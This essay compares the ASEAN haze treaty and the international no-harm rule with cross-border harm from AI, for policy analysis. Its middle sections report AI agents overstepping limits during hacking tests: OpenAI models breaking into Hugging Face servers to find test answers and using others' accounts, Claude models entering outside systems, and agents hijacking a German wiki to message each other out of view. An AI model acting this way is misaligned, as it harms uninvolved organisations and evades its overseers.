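# Cross-border AI harm among states committed to non-interference, and what the Southeast Asian haze agreement teaches

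## Non-interference and the duty not to harm other states

Transboundary haze is smoke from forest and land fires that drifts from one country into others. Southeast Asia has suffered from it since the 1980s, and most of it comes from burning peatland in Indonesia. The countries involved belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), a regional organisation of eleven states that decides by consultation and consensus. ASEAN's members had long before promised to stay out of one another's internal affairs when they signed the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution (the haze treaty) in 2002. The treaty came into force in 2003.

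Two norms therefore apply to the same smoke. Non-interference requires a state to leave its neighbours to govern their own territory. The no-harm rule of international law requires a state to take reasonable care that activity on its territory does not seriously damage other states. When smoke crosses a border, the affected government wants to know what the state where the fires burn did to prevent them. That question already concerns the other state's own laws, licences and officials.

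Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise the same difficulty. A company may develop a system in one country that does damage in another, whose government has no authority over the developer. States that guard their sovereignty closely have worked under the haze treaty for more than twenty years, so it is a useful case for judging what governments could agree on for AI.

### How drained peat makes haze

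Peat is partly rotted plant matter that builds up in waterlogged ground, where dead wood and leaves decay very slowly without oxygen. A wet peat swamp is hard to burn, but landholders who want to plant oil palm or pulpwood dig canals to drain it. The water table falls, and the upper peat dries into fuel that can be metres deep. Fire is a cheap way to clear the vegetation on top. Smallholders hold some of this land, and companies hold some under government licences called concessions.

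Dry peat smoulders, burning slowly without flame and with little oxygen. The fire spreads down and sideways below the surface, so a crew can put out everything visible while the peat underneath keeps burning, sometimes for weeks, until heavy rain soaks the ground again. Smouldering burns fuel incompletely, so it gives off much more smoke per tonne of fuel than an open blaze. The finest particles stay in the air for days. In the dry months, roughly June to October, the prevailing winds carry them north from Sumatra and Borneo towards Singapore and peninsular Malaysia.

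Most of Southeast Asia's peat, a fuel for haze fires, is in Indonesia. ASEAN's members hold 56 per cent of the world's tropical peatland, and Indonesia has over 70 per cent of that share, according to *Enhancing Transboundary Haze Pollution Cooperation in Southeast Asia (2003-2020)* (Charusombat, 2025). ASEAN figures reproduced in *Reinterpreting the ASEAN's Non-Interference Principle to Address Transboundary Haze Pollution Management Issues* (Boonkerdsap, 2026) imply that Indonesia's share is nearer 90 per cent, about 24.7 million hectares out of 27.5 million. In a separate haze zone further north, farmers in Thailand, Laos and Myanmar burn crop waste and scrub, and these countries are both sources and victims of the haze.

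The haze also harms Indonesia itself. Boonkerdsap cites an estimate of 16.1 billion US dollars in Indonesian losses from the 2015 haze, and school closures that affected about five million pupils. Indonesia, as the source state, therefore has its own reasons to stop the fires.

### Non-interference as ASEAN states and practises it

Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand committed to non-interference in one another's internal affairs in Article 2 of the *Treaty of Amity and Cooperation in Southeast Asia* (1976). The article also commits them to every state's right to exist free from external interference, subversion or coercion. Boonkerdsap traces the non-interference norm to the Cold War. Several of these states had been colonies, and their governments were worried about threats and military force from outside, not pollution.

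The signatories also agreed on a procedure for settling disputes. They must first try friendly negotiation. If that fails, a High Council of ministers, one from each party, can recommend mediation, inquiry or conciliation. But under Article 16, this procedure applies only if all parties to the dispute agree, so a source state that does not want to discuss its fires before the council can block the procedure by withholding its agreement. The 1976 treaty leaves open the other peaceful methods in the United Nations Charter, including arbitration and courts, but these also generally require both sides' consent.

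Thirty-one years later the organisation, by then with ten members, repeated the promise in ASEAN's *2007 Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007). Alongside non-interference, Article 2 commits members to "enhanced consultations" on matters that seriously affect their common interest, and to keeping out of any activity, including the use of their territory, that threatens another member's political and economic stability. The organisation's purposes include protecting the region's environment and responding effectively to "transboundary challenges". These clauses could support a fairly demanding regime.

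The rules on decisions make that hard. Under Article 20 of the ASEAN Charter, the basic principle is consultation and consensus. If members cannot reach consensus, the ASEAN Summit, made up of their heads of state or government, may choose another way to decide. Serious breaches of the Charter also go to the Summit, and no article bars the accused member from taking part. The "ASEAN Minus X" formula lets governments carry out economic commitments without a reluctant member, but only if there is a consensus to use it. The Charter has no such formula for environmental commitments.

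Much of ASEAN's restraint is custom. Boonkerdsap describes the habits that people in the region call the ASEAN Way: politeness, talks behind the scenes, negotiation without confrontation, and a preference for informal arrangements over legal ones. Governments do not lecture each other in public, but they may raise a shared worry informally when foreign ministers or leaders meet. Occasionally they go further. In April 2021, after the army seized power in Myanmar, ASEAN's leaders issued a five-point consensus on the crisis and called on Myanmar to carry it out. Boonkerdsap judges that even this departure was half-hearted and won little acceptance.

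Many scholars blame these habits for the haze treaty's weakness. Charusombat disagrees, pointing to the funds, procedures and peatland programmes that ASEAN added between 2003 and 2020, often with money from outside bodies such as the European Union. These additions are good evidence that states committed to non-interference can build institutions together, but weaker evidence that those institutions reduce haze, since Charusombat acknowledges that the treaty's mechanisms were not robust enough to do so significantly.

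### The no-harm rule, from Trail Smelter to due diligence

The rule's best-known source is a dispute over fumes from a Canadian company's zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States border. Sulphur dioxide drifted down the river valley into the state of Washington, and the American government complained of the damage. In a 1935 convention, Canada agreed to pay 350,000 dollars for damage before 1932, and both governments agreed to let three arbitrators settle the rest. The award, published as the *Trail Smelter Case* (1941) in the *Reports of International Arbitral Awards*, describes the access that this consent gave the arbitrators. They toured the American farmland and inspected the smelter. Each government could appoint a scientist to assist them, and automatic recorders measured the gas on the American side.

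In 1938 the tribunal ordered Canada to pay a further 78,000 dollars for damage between 1932 and 1937, according to InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental law. In its final decision in 1941, the tribunal held, in a sentence lawyers still cite, that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, in a way that injures another state's territory, property or people by fumes, "when the case is of serious consequence" and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the conduct of a private company and set rules for how the smelter should operate from then on.

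The holding sets a high threshold of harm and a high standard of proof, and the affected state bears much of the cost of meeting them. The United States also asked to be repaid for investigating the fumes, but the tribunal refused because it did not count those costs as part of the damage.

Sixty years later the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out the principle in detail in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Under Article 3 a source state must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm across borders, or at least to minimise the risk. "Significant" is a lower threshold than the Trail Smelter wording. In a June 2001 draft of its commentary, the International Law Commission (2001) explained that such harm must be more than detectable but need not be serious. The risk can be a high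 chance of significant harm or a low chance of disaster.

The duty is one of due diligence, meaning reasonable care. It concerns the source state's conduct, and the International Law Commission wrote that the state does not guarantee that no harm will occur. A government can take proper care and still see smoke cross the border in a bad year without breaching the duty. A careless government breaches it even when wet weather prevents fires.

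How much care is enough? The Commission's benchmark is that of "a good Government", one with a legal system and enough resources to control and monitor dangerous activities. Several things move the standard up or down:

- More dangerous activities call for more care, and the standard rises as technology and scientific knowledge advance.
- A poor state owes less than a rich one, but every state owes a minimum of vigilance, and poverty does not cancel the duty.
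- The state must look for risky activities. It cannot wait for others to point them out.
- It must require prior authorisation for such activities, base its decisions on an assessment of the risk abroad, and where necessary withdraw permission from operators who break the terms.

Where private companies run the plantations or factories, a government must set up a regulatory framework and apply it to meet this standard. Weak domestic law is a poor defence. The International Law Commission recalled the nineteenth-century *Alabama* arbitration between the United States and Britain, in which Britain defined due diligence as the care that governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal was unhappy with that definition because it overlooked a state's obligation to amend inadequate laws. After a chemical accident at a Sandoz plant polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government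 accepted that it had fallen short in regulating the industry.

The International Law Commission's articles are not a treaty. Pemmaraju (2023), who was special rapporteur for the work, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the United Nations General Assembly "took note" of them. As of July 2015, the Commission's official web page on the subject, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, listed no treaty based on them. The core duty of prevention is more firmly established. In the *Pulp Mills* case between Argentina and Uruguay, as Boonkerdsap recounts, the International Court of Justice derived it from due diligence and treated it as customary law, which binds states without a treaty. Indonesia and its neighbours therefore owe each other reasonable care whatever the haze treaty contains. They are less clearly bound by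 the articles' detailed procedures, such as the provision for an impartial fact-finding commission at the request of any party to a dispute, whereas the 1976 treaty requires every party's agreement to an inquiry.

The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission wanted to exclude damage from monetary or social policy, so it required a physical link between the activity and the harm, with no policy decision in between. Smoke from a peat fire easily meets this requirement, but software and data that cross a border fit it much less well.

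### Whether the two norms conflict

The simplest argument that non-interference does not conflict with the duty not to harm other states is that non-interference protects only a state's internal affairs. When smoke from Indonesia harms people in Singapore, that harm is not an internal affair of Indonesia, so Singapore can complain about it without interfering.

Boonkerdsap makes this argument in legal terms. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to read a treaty in good faith, by the ordinary meaning of its words and in the light of its object and purpose, and to take account of other rules that bind the parties. Boonkerdsap concedes that non-interference in ASEAN's Charter is very strict if read by its ordinary meaning alone. But the Charter's purposes include environmental protection as well as peace and stability, ASEAN's members have ratified the haze treaty,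 and the no-harm rule binds them too. Boonkerdsap concludes that members should be able to raise the issue of haze, debate each other's difficulties and agree joint measures without breaching the norm. Where a state cannot cope alone, capable neighbours could even step in to help without its consent.

The modest part of this seems right and hardly needs a reinterpretation, since the ASEAN Charter already calls for consultation on matters of common interest. Action without consent is much harder to defend. Boonkerdsap acknowledges that the haze treaty itself requires the receiving state's agreement to outside assistance. The no-harm rule doesn't authorize uninvited action either. It puts a duty on the source state, and the International Law Commission was careful to give affected states a right to be involved in managing the risk but no veto over the activity. A right to send in firefighters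 uninvited would go well beyond that. Another obstacle is practical, because a dispute over the Charter's meaning that can't be resolved elsewhere goes to the Summit, where the source state has a seat and decisions are normally made by consensus.

Defenders of strict non-interference can accept that smoke crosses borders and still object to outsiders judging whether the source state took enough care. According to Boonkerdsap, Indonesia has regarded haze as a domestic problem and its neighbours' activity on the matter as interference with its sovereignty. To find that Indonesia had taken poor care, somebody would have to ask whether its land laws were adequate, whether officials reviewed old concessions, how many inspectors a province employed and why a prosecutor dropped a case. Almost anyone would call those internal affairs. The International Law Commission's June 2001 draft would make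 the problem worse because it put the heavier burden of proof on the source state, which would have to open its files to show that it had taken care.

A duty to achieve a fixed result would be stricter than a duty of reasonable care, but it would intrude less on the source state. If states had to keep smoke at the border below a certain level, measurements in the affected state could settle most of the question of compliance, and nobody would need to examine how the source state governs itself. A duty of reasonable care is easier on governments that try and fail, but it requires someone to judge how hard they tried.

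The two norms are therefore compatible in principle, but they conflict when gathering evidence of harm requires an investigation inside another state. Canada and the United States overcame this conflict because Canada agreed in advance to let arbitrators investigate. The ASEAN states have left each government to decide case by case whether to allow an investigation.

### The basic AI terms

Evidence matters just as much for AI. Under the no-harm rule, a state is responsible for risks it knew or should have known about, and governments learn about a new technology's risks largely from what has already gone wrong.

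An **AI incident** is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm. A **near miss** is an event that could have caused harm but did not, perhaps because someone noticed in time. Near misses are easy to keep quiet about because no victim complains. **Frontier AI** means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

A **safety commitment** is a company's or government's public promise about AI safety that no court or authority enforces. It creates no duty of due diligence by itself. But if enough developers made the same promise and kept it, a government that demanded less of its own companies might find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

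## How AI causes harm across borders, and how that differs from smoke

Haze reaches Singapore only on the wind, whereas AI can cause harm across borders by at least three routes. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little human direction, can go beyond its task and damage an organisation in another country. People can use AI against victims abroad. A company can release a product in one country that harms people in another. There are documented cases of each from 2026, although the most famous case may not have crossed a border.

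### Agents that go beyond their task

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was.

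Five days later OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced that its own models were responsible. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing how well the models could hack, and that they had gone into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. The models also used other people's accounts on four other services. At Hugging Face, they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

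OpenAI wrote that its security team discovered the activity internally. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, citing Reuters, puts that discovery well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew about it. Both accounts could be true. Axios reports that a monitoring tool had raised an alarm earlier, on 27 June, but the staff on call let the test continue.

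According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hugging Face is based in New York. OpenAI is in San Francisco, so this is not clearly a cross-border case. But the agents chose Hugging Face because it might hold the answers, and they could just as easily have found a target in Jakarta.

The announcement led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations, the earliest in April. In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems, including one at a security company that the model had no information about.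 Anthropic managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It did not name any of the organisations or their countries, so outsiders can't tell whether this harm crossed a border either.

A clear cross-border case came to light in September. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that in May, OpenAI agents began turning DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, into a message board for one another. Independent researchers found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised agents, and counted more than 15,000 edits. Two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that OpenAI officials had already known for weeks. OpenAI confirmed the incident the day after the story appeared, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident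 report on the hijacked German wiki*.

The agents also left traces on a link shortener at the University of Toronto and on the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. They judge this activity closer to spam than to hacking. DseWiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, and Helmut Leitner, who lives in Austria and hosts the site, said that OpenAI had not been in touch. The harm was small, but it fell on people in other countries who had no part in the company's work.

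### People who use AI against victims abroad

Criminal gangs in mainland Southeast Asia run scam centres, many of them in the border regions of Myanmar, Laos and Cambodia. Workers in these centres defraud people around the world. Some work there willingly and others are victims of trafficking, as Tabla's *Online Scam Losses in Asia-Pacific Region up to $147 billion in 2025* (2026) notes. In July 2026 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that scams had cost people in East Asia, Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between 88.3 and 114.1 billion US dollars in 2025, at least three times the estimate for 2023, as McPherson reported for Reuters. The United States reported losses of 10 billion dollars in 2024 to scam operations based in Southeast Asia, according to UN News (2026).

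These totals include scams that involve no AI, so they are weak evidence of how much AI adds. The evidence on how the gangs use AI is better. B360's *Intl criminal groups use technology to expand in and beyond Asia* lists phishing messages, live deepfake video and voice calls, and translation that lets the gangs work in many languages at once.

A fake dating agency shows how AI can help people in one country harm people in another. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts running the agency, which were very likely in Cambodia and targeted Indonesian men. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how social media advertisements led the men to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human scammers then took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed for larger and larger payments. A few users gave their occupation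 as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. OpenAI estimated that the scam was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. It based this on what the scammers had typed, including status reports on each victim, and could not verify the sums.

OpenAI described a second Cambodian network in July 2026, in or around the border town of Poipet. WhatsApp provided the lead. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that users kept records of workers' debts and fines and discussed escape attempts, which suggested forced labour. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities.

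AI-assisted cyberattacks also cross borders, though the public evidence is stronger for attempts than for damage. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that groups allegedly linked to China had used ChatGPT to prepare phishing messages and malware aimed at Taiwan's semiconductor industry and at American universities and political groups (SiliconANGLE, 2025). OpenAI's safeguards blocked the openly malicious requests. By August 2026 German security agencies were warning that advanced models made attacks easier to automate, according to the OECD's machine-written summary, *German Authorities Warn of Increased AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026).

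Most of the detail in these cases comes from OpenAI, which polices its own users. It decides which operations to describe and sees only what happens on its own service.

### Products that harm people where they arrive

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's American AI company, and built into the social network X. Around the start of 2026, people were using it to turn photographs of real women and children into sexual images without their consent. Indonesia blocked access on 10 January and Malaysia on 11 January, according to DigiconAsia's *Indonesia, Malaysia and other countries clamp down on chatbot's deepfake fiasco* (2026). *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) reported that they were the first two countries to do so. The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January.

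The affected states found this harm themselves. *Indonesia among first to restrict access to Grok* (Carmona, 2026) reports that Indonesia's communications ministry acted after an initial investigation. Malaysia's regulator had documented repeated misuse and issued warnings. RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, adds that Grok's safeguards depended largely on users reporting images after they were made.

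In the Grok case, the person who typed the request and the person in the picture could both be Indonesian. Only the product had crossed the border, and xAI's decisions had made the abuse easy. The scam centres differ because the criminals are abroad, and the AI company is one of several suppliers whose tools they use.

### Where AI is harder to govern than haze

People in Singapore can see and smell haze, but the victims of AI agents may not notice anything, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's tests did not. Several jurisdictions already require incident reports, yet the public has learned of such incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved, as GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out.

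Scam victims eventually know they have lost money, but they may never learn whether AI was involved. Kim Sawyer, a former university professor in Melbourne whose family lost more than 2.5 million dollars, told UN News that the scammer had a British accent and used all the right financial terms. Either a fluent person or software could have done that. Of the cases here, only Grok's images were plain for anyone to see.

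It can also be hard to establish who is responsible for harm caused by AI. A satellite can locate a fire and so identify the state that has to answer for it, even if nobody can prove who lit it. Hugging Face had a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder and still could not identify the model or its developer. The researchers who found the German case had to infer OpenAI's role from usernames, traffic from a cloud service the company sometimes uses, and repeated visits to the site by its employees.

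Even when the participants are known, it may be unclear which country is the source state. The fake dating agency had workers in Cambodia, Chinese-speaking supervisors, an American company's model and Indonesian victims. Cambodia is the natural candidate, since the fraud was probably run from there and its police could raid the building, but the company that could read the scammers' messages was in the United States. The no-harm rule developed around smelters and rivers, where the dangerous activity and the people able to control it were usually in the same country.

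AI can also cause harm much faster than haze does. Haze builds up over days or weeks, in a dry season that governments can see coming. OpenAI's models carried out the attack on Hugging Face in hours, when a human hacker would have needed weeks, according to sources cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). That is too little time for any ASEAN consultation. The harm can also take months to come to light. Anthropic found in July what had begun in April, and the public learned in September about agents that had occupied the German site since May. So governments may have no chance to talk while the harm is happening, and no reason to do so afterwards until somebody discloses it.

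Finally, the state where AI harm originates may suffer less from it than Indonesia does from its own haze. Scam money flows towards the places that host the scams, and McPherson reports that the syndicates exploit corruption there. Countries that host frontier developers suffer some of the harm themselves. Americans were among the victims of OpenAI's agents, and in August 2026 the Alabama attorney general's office sent the company a subpoena over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. Such domestic pressure can make the systems safer for foreigners too, but a chatbot that failed only in Indonesian would be unlikely to prompt much of it.

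### Where AI is easier

Haze has many sources, and no official in Jakarta can stop the burning in Sumatra and Borneo with one instruction. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and each can change how its models behave everywhere it runs them. Anthropic, for example, stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts in a review.

This advantage is greatest for agents and consumer products. It is smaller for criminal use, because criminals are numerous and can switch suppliers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes attackers who appeared to use several companies' models, so a ban by one company may only send them to another. They can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Hugging Face used one to investigate the attack after the safety filters on commercial models had blocked its requests.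 A criminal whose requests were blocked could also switch to one, and the developer would have no account to close.

AI systems also tend to leave better records than fires do. Anthropic's staff identified all three break-ins, including the one from April, within a day of starting to look. Hugging Face took hours to complete a reconstruction that would usually have taken days. An investigator who reaches a burnt plantation weeks after the fire has no comparable records.

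The developer usually holds the records and decides who may see them. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the Hugging Face incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. The alarm of 27 June fell outside those dates. In October 2026 Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told other leaders that what people know about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). As with haze, an affected state needs evidence that somebody else controls, although with AI the evidence is often held by a company.

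More people can stop AI harm than can put out a peat fire. OpenAI could deactivate the research model that took part in the breach, and it could ban the scammers' accounts. WhatsApp could spot a criminal network and tell OpenAI about it without asking any government. Affected states can also act themselves. Indonesia could block Grok, whereas Singapore cannot keep out smoke. But a block doesn't stop people elsewhere from making images, and it doesn't protect against a foreign AI agent that breaks into a local company or a scammer who phones from Poipet.

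### Developers outside ASEAN

The largest difference is location. Indonesia's fires burn inside ASEAN, and Indonesian ministers attend the meetings where the region discusses them. Most frontier developers are in the United States and China, which are not members. Even if all eleven ASEAN governments agreed on how companies should test their agents, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and China's DeepSeek would have no obligation to follow the agreement.

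Because ASEAN decides by consensus, the main source state can hold up any decision on haze that it dislikes. With frontier AI, ASEAN's members mostly receive the harm and have few developers of their own to protect, so they should find it easier to agree. But their agreement would achieve less, because it would cover few developers. Non-interference is also a smaller obstacle with AI. When Indonesia blocked Grok, it was regulating its own territory and did not need to judge how the United States governs itself.

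ASEAN lacks leverage over foreign AI developers. The European Union depends on them too. The companies its AI Office is starting to monitor include OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Fortune (2026). But the EU has a large market, a common law on AI and an executive that can fine companies. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, an official told Foo (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). ASEAN has no body with comparable powers.

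Scam centres are the exception, and the case most like haze. They operate in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, which are ASEAN members, as are many of the countries where the victims live. To judge whether Cambodia had taken reasonable care, another government would have to ask about Cambodia's police, border towns and corrupt officials. The fake dating agency cheated Indonesians, so this time Indonesia would be asking such questions rather than objecting to them, as it did over haze.

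## What the haze treaty requires and what it leaves to consent

The haze treaty was ASEAN's third attempt in seven years to deal with the smoke. The first two were non-binding plans, and the treaty adopted much of their content.

### The plans of 1995 and 1997

After heavy haze in 1994, environment ministers from Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore met in Kuala Lumpur in June 1995 and adopted a plan to cooperate on cross-border pollution. The plan also covered hazardous waste and pollution from ships, according to ASEAN's joint press statement (1995). On haze, governments agreed to name contact points, share what they knew about forest fires, and develop a common air-quality index and a regional fire-danger rating system, according to Tay's *Fires and Haze in Southeast Asia* (2002). That September, senior officials set up a Haze Technical Task Force chaired by Indonesia, according to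 the *Environment* chapter of ASEAN's annual report.

*ASEAN's Adaptive Institutional Responses to Transboundary Haze Pollution* (Ryu and Lee, 2026) points out that the 1995 plan had no timetable or reporting requirements, and that each government could decide what to do under it. When severe fires broke out in 1997, governments had taken very few of the agreed steps. The one exception Tay found was that Singapore was sending Indonesia satellite images of fires. Otherwise, Indonesia made separate emergency arrangements with Malaysia and Singapore.

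The 1997 smoke left some 20 million people breathing potentially harmful air for long periods. In December the ministers met in Singapore and adopted a regional action plan, under which Malaysia would lead the work on prevention, Singapore on monitoring and Indonesia on firefighting. Their press statement (ASEAN, 1997) blamed no country. The ministers were pleased that ASEAN solidarity had survived the haze, and Indonesia thanked its neighbours for their understanding.

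The second plan, ASEAN's *1997 Regional Haze Action Plan* (1997), set deadlines. Each government had until March 1998 to write a national plan, which was to include a ban on open burning, and to list its firefighters and equipment. By June 1998 each was to have a way of sending the task force regular updates during a fire. The updates would cover the number and location of hotspots (points of unusual heat detected by satellite and taken as a sign of fire), whether crews had enough resources, and how effective enforcement was. The task force would meet monthly to review progress. These were fairly probing requests for an organisation that avoids questions about internal affairs.

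But the plan set no penalty for a government that missed a date or sent no update. At a review in April 1998, ASEAN agreed to create joint firefighting arrangements for Sumatra and for Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo. Discussion of joint funding had produced no agreement by the time Tay wrote. Fires broke out again in 1998 and 1999, and Tay attributes the clearer skies that followed to unusually wet weather.

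### From plan to treaty

Governments negotiated the treaty between March and September 2001, with legal help from the United Nations Environment Programme, and signed it on 10 June 2002. In a press release that day, ASEAN described it as a legal basis for the work already under way under the 1997 plan. The treaty binds every state that ratifies it and allows no reservations, so a government cannot join and exempt itself from particular articles. It came into force after six ratifications, without Indonesia, which joined only in 2015.

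The treaty made the duties binding but no more precise. It sets no deadline for governments to have a law or a national plan in place. Article 25 requires reports on implementation but leaves their form and frequency to the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of governments that have joined. The non-binding plan of 1997 was more specific on both points.

Suppose a fire starts on drained peat in a concession in Riau, a province of Sumatra, and the wind carries the smoke to Singapore. Indonesia and Singapore are both parties to the haze agreement.

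### What Indonesia must do before the fire

Under Article 3, states have the sovereign right to exploit their own resources under their own policies, and the responsibility to ensure that activities under their control do not damage the environment or human health in other states. This responsibility is the no-harm rule. It does not require the damage to be "significant", so on its face it is stricter than the International Law Commission's version, but Article 3 only lists principles to guide the parties. *Haze Yet Again Polluting the ASEAN Sub-region* (ISIS Focus, 2015) points out that the treaty has no rule on a state's liability for damage.

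Article 9 sets out the practical duties of prevention. Indonesia must develop laws and programmes to promote a "zero burning policy", identify and monitor areas prone to fire, and strengthen local firefighting. It must also ensure that measures are taken to control open burning and to prevent people from clearing land with fire. A zero burning policy may still allow some controlled burning, which the treaty defines partly by each country's own rules.

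Indonesia must regulate land clearance, but it can choose its own penalties and how many inspectors to send to Riau. If local officials never visited the concession, Singapore could reasonably argue that Indonesia had failed to "ensure" anything. The treaty does not appoint anyone to decide whether that argument is right.

Under Article 7, Indonesia must also monitor its fire-prone areas and name a national monitoring centre, which follows national procedures. Article 8 requires this centre to send its data at agreed intervals to the treaty's regional haze centre. The haze centre is supposed to combine the national data and, "where possible", send each government an assessment of the risks. It depends on what governments send and has no right to inspect. In November 2026 the haze centre was still awaiting ratifications.

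### What Indonesia must do when the fire starts

The treaty's firmest duty, in Article 7, is that parties "shall initiate immediate action to control or to put out the fires" when fires occur. A government that watched the Riau concession burn and sent nobody would plainly breach it. But the duty is only to start acting, and peat fires are slow to put out. The treaty does not specify how many crews would be enough.

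Article 11 requires each government to make sure it can mobilise the equipment, people and money it needs, and to tell the other parties what arrangements it has made. The article sets no minimum for these resources either.

Under Article 5, the national authority acts first to put out the fire. If it declares an emergency, it may ask the haze centre for assistance. Singapore cannot declare an emergency on Indonesia's behalf, however bad the air in Singapore becomes.

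### What Singapore can ask for

Article 4 requires a source state to "respond promptly" when a state that is or may be affected by the smoke asks for relevant information or consultations. Singapore can therefore ask as soon as smoke threatens to reach it, without proving damage.

Suppose a state affected by the haze asks Indonesia which company holds the concession where the fires are burning and what the police have found. Indonesia would breach the treaty if it never replied. But if it said that the case was under investigation and company records were confidential, a breach would be much less clear, because the treaty does not define "relevant" information or require a full answer.

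A similar duty to respond would be useful for AI, but a government can look up its own land licences more easily than an AI developer's records. The source state would need a domestic law giving it access to those records before it could share any information from them.

Singapore can also offer firefighters and aircraft. Under Article 12, Indonesia must promptly decide whether it can accept the offer and tell Singapore its decision. Help may come only with Indonesia's consent, and Indonesia doesn't have to give reasons for refusing. If it accepts, Article 13 puts the foreign crews under Indonesia's overall direction unless the two governments agree otherwise, and Article 14 requires Indonesia to ease their entry and exempt their equipment from tax. Likewise, if Indonesia asks for aircraft, Singapore must answer promptly but has no duty to send any.

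The principle of non-interference is clearest in these articles on assistance, and also easiest to defend, since few governments would let foreign crews in uninvited. The consent rule does more harm when a government refuses help and then fails to control the fire itself. The treaty has no provision for that case, such as requiring the government to explain its refusal or accept observers.

The treaty also creates a fund. Article 20 says the parties "shall" make "voluntary contributions" to it, so a government that pays nothing breaks no clear rule. The parties must approve money from any other source. In 2007 the Conference of the Parties set a target of 500,000 US dollars, and by 2015 the fund had collected 350,000, according to Ryu and Lee. They also cite a World Bank estimate that the 2019 fires cost Indonesia about 5.2 billion dollars. A fund this small could not pay for large-scale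 firefighting.

### If Indonesia does too little

Singapore's best option under the treaty is probably Article 18, which lets any party request an extraordinary meeting of the Conference of the Parties with the support of only one other party. With Malaysia's backing, Singapore could put the Riau fire on the agenda even if Indonesia objected.

The Conference of the Parties reviews the treaty's implementation and must take "such action as is necessary" to make it effective, but the treaty doesn't list any sanctions the conference could impose. Amendments and new protocols, which could add detailed standards, need a consensus of all parties. An amendment takes effect only after every party has formally accepted it. Indonesia could therefore block any new obligation, although it could not stop a meeting from being called.

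Article 27 requires the parties to settle any dispute over interpretation or compliance "amicably by consultation or negotiation", and this would apply if Singapore claimed that Indonesia had broken the treaty. The haze treaty provides no mediator, fact-finding panel, arbitrator or court. It leaves earlier agreements untouched, so Singapore could still propose taking the dispute to the High Council under the 1976 treaty, but Indonesia could block that.

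The treaty requires Indonesia to answer questions, respond to offers of help and negotiate. If the negotiations fail, nobody has authority under the treaty to find that Indonesia neglected its duties or to order it to pay for Singapore's medical costs or lost business. The no-harm rule still applies outside the treaty, but a case based on it would need a court or tribunal that both states accepted.

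At least one Indonesian official saw the treaty's lack of penalties as a reason to join. Arief Yuwono of the environment ministry assured civil servants in Riau that no article of the treaty exposed Indonesia to a civil suit, according to Eco-Business' *No civil suits for haze pollution*. He spoke to them before a meeting with parliament about ratification.

### Too weak, or as strong as the region would accept?

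When Indonesia deposited its ratification in January 2015, every ASEAN member had joined. Heilmann, in *After Indonesia's Ratification*, still expected the treaty to do little to reduce haze because its mechanisms were "too weak". Heilmann blames the ASEAN Way, and Kittijarot, in *The Assessment of the ASEAN Agreement on Transboundary Haze Pollution*, similarly traces the treaty's ineffectiveness to consultation and consensus.

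Heilmann describes the design as a "non-binding approach", which is slightly inaccurate because the duties to act against fires and to answer requests do bind the parties. But the treaty provides no one to apply those duties when a government disagrees about what they require.

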